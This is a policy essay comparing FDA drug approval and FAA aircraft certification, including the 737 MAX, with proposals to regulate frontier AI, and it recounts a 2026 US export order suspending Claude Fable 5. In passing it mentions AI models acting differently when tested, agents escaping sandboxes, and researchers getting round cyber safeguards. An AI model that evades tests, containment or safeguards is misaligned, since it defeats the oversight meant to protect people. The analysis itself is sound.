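In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Much of the earlier delay therefore probably came from a shortage of staff, which Congress could fix without lowering the standard of proof. The fees make the FDA financially dependent on the industry, but a company pays whether or not its drug is approved, and it can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, as bond issuers could when choosing a credit rating agency.

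The deadlines also raised safety concerns. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with all other approved drugs. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, the near-deadline drugs were four to five times as likely to need a serious warning or leave the market later. The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. It also objected that it approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

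After the researchers corrected their data, the gap was smaller but still large. About 15 per cent of the 88 near-deadline drugs had run into severe safety problems, against 5 per cent of the others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The 15 per cent is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few cases would change the ratio noticeably. In the original study, drugs that missed the deadline also did better than those approved just before it. They should include some of the hardest cases, which is evidence against the explanation that near-deadline drugs had more problems because difficult drugs take longer to review. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals led to more safety problems.

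Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, was one of the drugs approved at the deadline. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month review. The following year, a trial with about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change a drug's label, so it negotiated with Merck, and a warning appeared only in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the risk. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and further trials.

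Even an unhurried reviewer will miss some dangers. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one death. Regulators have withdrawn fewer than 2 per cent of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. However, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research showing that about a third of the drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 needed significant safety action later, most often a prominent new warning. A drug's safety is therefore still being tested after approval, on more people and with continued monitoring.

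### Why regulators fear one mistake more than the other

Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy for keeping thalidomide off the market, but it is hard to think of an official who became famous for approving a good drug quickly. People who had heart attacks after taking Vioxx knew what they had taken and could sue, and Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle their claims. People who die while a drug that might have saved them is still under review have usually never heard of the drug.

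Peltzman noticed similar caution in hospitals, where committees choose many of the drugs. One year after launch, new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had 5.6 per cent of hospital sales in their categories but 14 per cent of sales elsewhere. After four years the hospitals had almost caught up. He tentatively suggests that a large institution fears publicity because one wrong choice affects many patients. If so, Congress could not remove the FDA's bias towards caution simply by telling it to be bolder.

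The bias weakens when patients know about the drugs they are waiting for. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses, which lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that researchers expect to predict a real benefit (FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*). The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

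This produced its own false approvals. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature births, because it raised the level of a hormone. The later trial found no meaningful reduction in premature births, but the FDA withdrew its approval only in 2023, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. The manufacturer had used its legal right to contest the withdrawal.

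### When does an approval gate pay?

Suppose developers submit 100 AI models to a regulator and two of them are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe ones. On average it stops 1.8 dangerous models, misses 0.2 and blocks 4.9 safe ones. Although the test is fairly accurate, nearly three out of four blocked models are safe, because dangerous models are rare.

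Let *H* be the harm that one dangerous model would do, *D* the loss from blocking a safe model, and *d* the cost of delaying one model while the regulator tests it. The gate pays when

1.8*H* > 4.9*D* + 100*d*.

If *D* is $1 billion and *d* is $100 million, the right-hand side is $14.9 billion, so the gate is worth having if *H* exceeds about $8.3 billion. At $5 billion per dangerous model, the regulator would prevent $9 billion of harm at a cost of $14.9 billion, and society would be better off without the gate. At $1 trillion, it would prevent $1.8 trillion of harm, which would justify even a slow and clumsy gate.

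The break-even point also depends on the test and on the length of the review:

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models blocked | Delay cost per model | Harm at which the gate breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | $100 million | $8.3 billion |
| 50% | 20% | $100 million | $29.6 billion |
| 99% | 1% | $100 million | $5.5 billion |
| 90% | 5% | $50 million | $5.5 billion |

A poor test more than triples the harm needed to justify the gate. Halving the delay helps about as much as making the test nearly perfect, because the regulator delays all 100 models but wrongly blocks only a few. The result depends even more on how many models are dangerous. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the gate with the original test would break even at about $167 billion in harm.

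These sums leave out how developers respond. A company that expects a strict test may build a safer model or none at all, and the latter is probably much of what Peltzman measured. The sums also hold only if blocking a model prevents the harm. Requiring approval prevents less harm if a foreign developer releases an equivalent a month later, or if the model does damage before anyone submits it.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

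Before Hinton, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argued at a Senate hearing in May 2023 for licensing AI much as the FDA approves drugs, and Sam Altman agreed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "a great analogy". Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called this "a terrible idea", arguing that delays in approving drugs cause more deaths than hasty approvals do. The MONITOR Act, now before Congress, includes a licensing proposal.

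Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as licensing that depends on experiments the company must carry out. They argue that simply copying the system for medicines would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. Risks can also spread from one system to others, and many parties share the work of building and running a model. They do not reject the idea outright, and they expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to make some of these problems more manageable.

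A drug trial has an endpoint, an outcome chosen in advance, such as survival after five years. AI has no agreed equivalent. Even for medical AI, where the aim should be easier to state, *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) finds no settled benchmarks for some fundamental questions. A good score on a safety test is at best a surrogate endpoint, which can mislead, as it did with Makena. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, which a drug cannot do. The regulator might believe that it catches 90 per cent of dangerous models when the true figure is much lower.

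The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, which lets it compare the benefits with the risks for a group of patients. Tobey and colleagues quote a warning from a medical summit that AI tools can do so many tasks "as to seriously challenge" this approach. A regulator could instead test every model for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, as developers do under their own policies, but it would then have no single benefit to weigh against them. A patient also accepts a drug's side effects in the hope of getting better, whereas some of an AI model's risks fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

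Models also change after release, as developers update them and customers connect them to new tools. A model that only produces text can do less damage than the same model acting as an agent, so a regulator has to specify which version it tested and under what conditions, as Libnanews' *AI* points out. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that contain AI. Guidance it finalised in August 2025 lets manufacturers get permission in advance for later changes if they describe the changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess the effects, according to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*. This approach suits planned updates better than abilities that nobody expected.

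Financial Express' *Same as pharma* presents the Hugging Face breach as a reason to test models before release, but OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. The rules on human drug trials are a better precedent, because after thalidomide Congress regulated the experiments as well as the sale. An AI agency could likewise require permission for risky training runs and internal tests. A Phase 1 drug trial limits the danger by starting with a few dozen people, and its side effects can harm hardly anyone else. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be contained, but they got out of their sandboxes, so the agency would need to judge the containment as well as the model.

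Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst, told Sky News Arabia that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date after six months. He also objects that only the largest companies could afford a process costing up to $1 billion, and he prefers compulsory insurance and liability. His comparison exaggerates the likely delay. Drug trials are slow mainly because researchers must recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them, whereas many AI tests take days or weeks. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would also exempt start-ups. Still, if a model does last only six months, a two-month review would use up a third of its commercial life, and a review that took ten months, the FDA's target, would outlast the model.

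An AI agency would also have trouble hiring experts. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), and most researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them. The FDA's experience suggests that a regulator can let companies run the experiments as long as it has enough specialists to check the results and the power to refuse approval. Fees could pay for those specialists, as they have at the FDA since 1992. But the FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, while an AI agency would depend on perhaps half a dozen, each of which could also offer the agency's reviewers much better-paid jobs.

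## A regulator that delegates: aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FDA lets drug companies run their own trials but judges the results itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets an aircraft manufacturer's employees judge much of the evidence on the agency's behalf.

The system that included this arrangement had an excellent safety record for decades. In August 2018 the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. Only one passenger died on US airlines from 2010 to 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, gives a worldwide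 rate of one fatal airline crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The later period includes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified as safe in March 2017.

### How flying became safe

Better engines, navigation and flight simulators explain part of the improvement. Four institutions usually get credit for much of the rest:

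- **Type certification.** A manufacturer must show that a new design meets detailed safety rules before airlines may fly it.
- **Independent investigation.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US crashes. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator, but it can only recommend changes. Its conclusions can't serve as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.
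- **Confidential incident reporting.** Pilots and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons.
- **International minimum standards.** The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards that its member states apply through their own regulators. It can't ground an aircraft itself.

A crash in 1974 led to the reporting system. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told TWA's. NASA has collected reports of such mistakes since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

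### Why the FAA lets Boeing check Boeing

Congress allows the FAA to delegate certification because the agency doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft. Under a system dating from 2005, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to set up a unit of its own employees, who decide whether parts of the design meet FAA rules. These employees are supposed to act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them.

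The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for its own staff. On the 737 MAX, however, Boeing's share of certification tasks grew from 32 per cent (28 of 87) in 2013 to 87 per cent (79 of 91) by November 2016.

Most aviation regulators delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator supervises it properly. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing was understaffed, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the MAX. Regulators that delegate because they lack experts still need some to decide what they can safely hand over.

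The representatives were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A representative has only one employer, whereas a private auditor who upsets one client may have others. The FAA did not always support the representatives either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases of what it calls regulatory capture, in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

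### How MCAS got through

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even though the angle was safe.

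Because the MAX was a modification of an approved design, the FAA mainly had to examine what had changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects.

Boeing also had a financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 aircraft on order and options for 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

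| Date | What happened at Boeing | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes four seconds | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training | A representative agreed to the plan; the committee found no evidence that he or she told the FAA |
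| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS; hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA officials who agreed to remove it learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data after a test flight, but colleagues dismissed them | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, and planned to fix it in 2020 | Boeing told the FAA and airlines only after the first crash |

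Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says its employees repeatedly mentioned the system by name to regulators and described it as new. This defence is partly fair, since the FAA knew MCAS existed. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had initially presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely. Different groups at the FAA also received different information, which made it hard for anyone to see the whole system.

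Boeing developed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The most important change came in March 2016, when Boeing gave it more power to move the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, at low speeds. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed, or update the certification documents to reflect the change. Because MCAS had been removed from the manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign and had the authority to stop it, said he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, although others at the company knew of these dangers.

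The House report, written by Democratic staff, often reads like a prosecution, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA itself commissioned, supports the report's main points about certification. It is less clear how much of Boeing's conduct was illegal. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. An FAA draft review from February 2019 found no breach of certification rules, but an aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe if the rules don't anticipate how its systems will interact.

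### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, which allowed them to land safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had cut power to the motor. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

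Within days, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions that did not mention MCAS by name. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing corrected the software. If those 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of at least one in any five-month period would be about 19 per cent. The immediate risk was probably lower because the fleet was still small, but it was not negligible. A year later the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

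On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from both MAX crashes to 346. Another false sensor reading had activated MCAS four times.

### Four days in March 2019

- **Sunday 10 March.** The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed.
- **Monday 11 March.** The FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify action, so the MAX could keep flying. China grounded its fleet.
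- **Tuesday 12 March.** Australia, Singapore, Britain, France, Germany and others had now grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
- **Wednesday 13 March.** Canada also grounded the MAX. Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage indicated retracted wing flaps, a condition in which MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the aircraft at 3 p.m.

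The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause, while the other regulators acted on suspicion. A rough calculation supports the other regulators. If the MAX had made 500,000 flights by then, a rate of one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights would give an expected 0.2 crashes and a less than 2 per cent chance of two or more. Coincidence was possible, but grounding 387 aircraft for a few days would have done far less harm than a third crash. The FAA also got some of its decisive evidence from Boeing, so it depended on the manufacturer even when deciding whether to ground the MAX.

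### What other regulators add

Other countries could act because they controlled their own airspace and airlines. Suppose each of three regulators has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent. If two of them accept the third's findings, the chance is 30 per cent.

Before the crashes, aviation was closer to the second case. Under mutual recognition, a country accepts much of the certification work done by the manufacturer's home regulator. This saves dozens of countries from repeating expensive tests, but it also spread the FAA's mistake to 59 airlines around the world. Only eight of the people killed on the Ethiopian flight were US citizens, so most victims had no political influence over the agency that approved the aircraft.

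AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the review's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. Europe's regulator then made its own assessment and let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023. China may have been more cautious, or its poor relations with the United States may have prolonged the ban. When every country can veto an aircraft, it can be hard to tell whether a veto is motivated by safety or by a trade dispute.

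### The reforms of 2020

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve new representatives individually, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with them. Before delegating decisions on critical design features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

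Implementation has been slow. The act called for manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards. The FAA issued the rule requiring them only in 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against representatives but could still punish them through their pay.

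A month before that report, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. The failure was in production rather than design, so it is weak evidence about the new certification rules, but it showed that Boeing still needed close supervision. The FAA limited production of the MAX. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

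### Which of these methods would work for AI?

An AI regulator would have reason to delegate from the start, since most of the experts work for the developers. In August 2026 an opinion column in Semafor reported that the US government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework it did not plan to publish. The FAA had decades of experience and detailed rules when it supervised Boeing. An AI agency with neither should probably run the most dangerous tests itself and require developers to report any change that makes a model more powerful, even late in the review.

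Foreign regulators would also be less able to protect their citizens. A country can keep a grounded aircraft out of its airspace, but banning an AI model doesn't stop agents that run abroad from breaking into local computers.

Incident reporting looks more promising, because there have already been many AI incidents, often with nobody physically hurt. Some OpenAI staff had information about the agents' message board that did not reach the leaders overseeing repairs, much as United's warning did not reach TWA's pilots. A confidential reporting system could also warn other developers. Serious incidents would need an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which, unlike METR, can investigate without the company's invitation.

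Suppose that 99 out of 100 incidents caused by a flaw are minor and one is a catastrophe. If developers fix the flaw after the first incident, there is a 1 per cent chance that the incident was the catastrophe. If they need ten incidents to recognise the flaw, the chance of a catastrophe among them is almost 10 per cent. Prompt reporting therefore helps a great deal, but only if the flaw usually causes minor incidents. An AI system that behaved well until it had the means to do enormous damage would not cause minor incidents first.

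| Aviation's method | What it learns from | Could it prevent a harm that happens only once? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Crashes | No |
| Grounding after a crash | The first crash | No |
| Confidential reporting | Mistakes and near misses | Only if minor incidents with the same cause come first |
| Certification and international standards | Analysis and tests, but also past crashes | Only if someone foresees the danger |

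The Semafor column makes a similar point about loss of human control over AI. Safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes, but if people could permanently lose control of an AI system, they would need to prevent the first such loss rather than learn from it.

Fail-safe design depends less on past accidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended removing hazards through design where possible, rather than relying on pilots to react correctly. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to show that a model would stay contained even if on-call staff misread every alarm. Developers can test this before anything goes wrong, though only against the escape routes they have thought of.

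## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it used a power that Congress had given it for that purpose. No US agency had an equivalent power over AI models in June 2026, but the Commerce Department used export law to take Claude Fable 5 off the market within hours.

### From release to shutdown in three days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

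On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got round some of the safeguards against using Fable 5 for cyberattacks, according to media reports summarised in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. Officials then had several calls with Amodei.

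At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, an individual licence before any "foreign person" anywhere in the world could access either model. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

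On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained suspended even though it had more safeguards; it was for the general public, while Mythos 5 was only for organisations that officials had vetted. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

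In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic also added a filter against the method that Amazon had reported. The filter blocks harmless coding requests more often, which inconvenienced users even after the model came back.

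### How export law became an emergency brake

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the regulations, which also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country.

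BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, which can take months. But it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as ordinary licensing decisions do. S&P Global (2026) reports that no such review took place before the Fable 5 order.

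It is doubtful that the law reached that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5's users see its answers but not its parameters or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Commerce could answer that a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers to millions of questions, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic itself has often complained about. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that a computer runs, and the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

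The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He finds the legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for an attack, might themselves count as controlled technology. However, he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

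The letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little reason to rule on them.

Even a lawful export order is a poor tool for deciding whether a model is safe. It sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they would misuse a model. Taken literally, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a British engineer at Anthropic who might have been repairing its safeguards. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. Cutting off everyone may have been the intention. In a reporter's post, copied on the website Backlist, Amodei tells Lutnick that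 Anthropic can't keep the model available under these terms, and Lutnick answers, "That's the point." The post is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the breadth of the letter.

Export law is even less useful before release. It could keep foreign staff away from a model in training, but it couldn't stop their American colleagues from running it, so it would not have prevented the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". He wanted the administration to ask Congress for a suitable law.

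### Was the danger real?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Anthropic disputes nearly every part of his account.

| Disputed point | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
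| How serious was the flaw? | It could help someone get a cyber weapon working | It was narrow, and less capable models could do the same things |
| Did officials try to settle the matter first? | They spent hours asking the company to cooperate | They gave no earlier warning of a national security threat |
| What was the decision based on? | The government's own assessment of the risk | A report from Amazon, which officials described only verbally before the order |
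| Had anyone exploited the flaw? | Officials reportedly suspected a group linked to China | The White House never raised this, and nobody had shown the company a harmful result |

The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler named CAISI when a congresswoman asked him who in the department assesses such risks.

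But most of this comes from Anthropic, which wanted to restore its product, or from security specialists who wanted to use it. Even strong safeguards may not be enough for an unusually capable model. The government may also have known something about potential attackers that it couldn't share. Nobody outside the government can judge whether it did, because Lutnick's letter gave no technical reasons.

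Weak evidence can justify a short pause. Suppose a suspension costs $50 million a day and prevents $5 billion of damage if the flaw is serious. If engineers need three days to find out, the pause costs $150 million and is worthwhile when the chance of a serious flaw is above 3 per cent. If they need 18 days, it costs $900 million and the chance has to be above 18 per cent. Commerce could therefore have been right to suspend Fable 5 that Friday but wrong to keep it suspended until the end of the month. The letter applied "until further notice", so it did not require officials to reconsider.

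The suspension also hurt people outside the United States. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was suspended. President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Several European politicians called for their countries to build their own AI. If they succeed, Europeans will depend less on decisions in Washington, but more companies will be competing to build the most advanced AI, and a US order will stop a smaller share of them.

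### Did the quarrel with the Pentagon matter?

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had rejected a contract that would have let the Defense Department use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it was worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk" for its contractors, and Anthropic went to court. Some observers suspected that the June order was further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

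There is some evidence of hostility toward Anthropic. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order as proof that his department had been right to throw the company out. According to The Next Web (2026), people close to the negotiations said the talks went more smoothly because Amodei took a hands-off role, and Lutnick addressed his later letters to another executive. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

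However, Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which also counts against the idea of a personal vendetta. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to start with only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

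Hegseth's remark shows what he thought of Anthropic, but he didn't issue the order, and no public document shows that the quarrel caused it. The quarrel probably did make officials less willing to believe Amodei's claim that the flaw was minor. A published standard would have made it much easier to tell whether officials treated Anthropic differently from other companies.

### The review framework

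Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order on how the government would examine new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability, a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the first outside users.

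The government can get access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The threshold for coverage concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would not be covered.

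Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. In September, CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor a developer has to reveal the result of a review, or even that one took place.

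The public can't compile a full list of the models officials have reviewed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Officials previewed GPT-5.6 for a month in an improvised version of the review, before the framework existed. Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. Its later frontier models may well have gone through a review, but the promise doesn't prove that they did.

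### Is the review voluntary?

On paper, government approval of frontier models is voluntary. The executive order states that nothing in its section on those models authorises a compulsory licence, and by early December Congress had passed none of the bills on the subject, one of which would make approval compulsory. The deadlines that officials agreed with the signatories of the White House accord on 3 December concern the companies' own controls and auditors.

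A frontier developer would be taking a considerable risk by refusing, and Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the path in the executive order. In June, the official who spoke to Axios said any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had warned OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 without approval.

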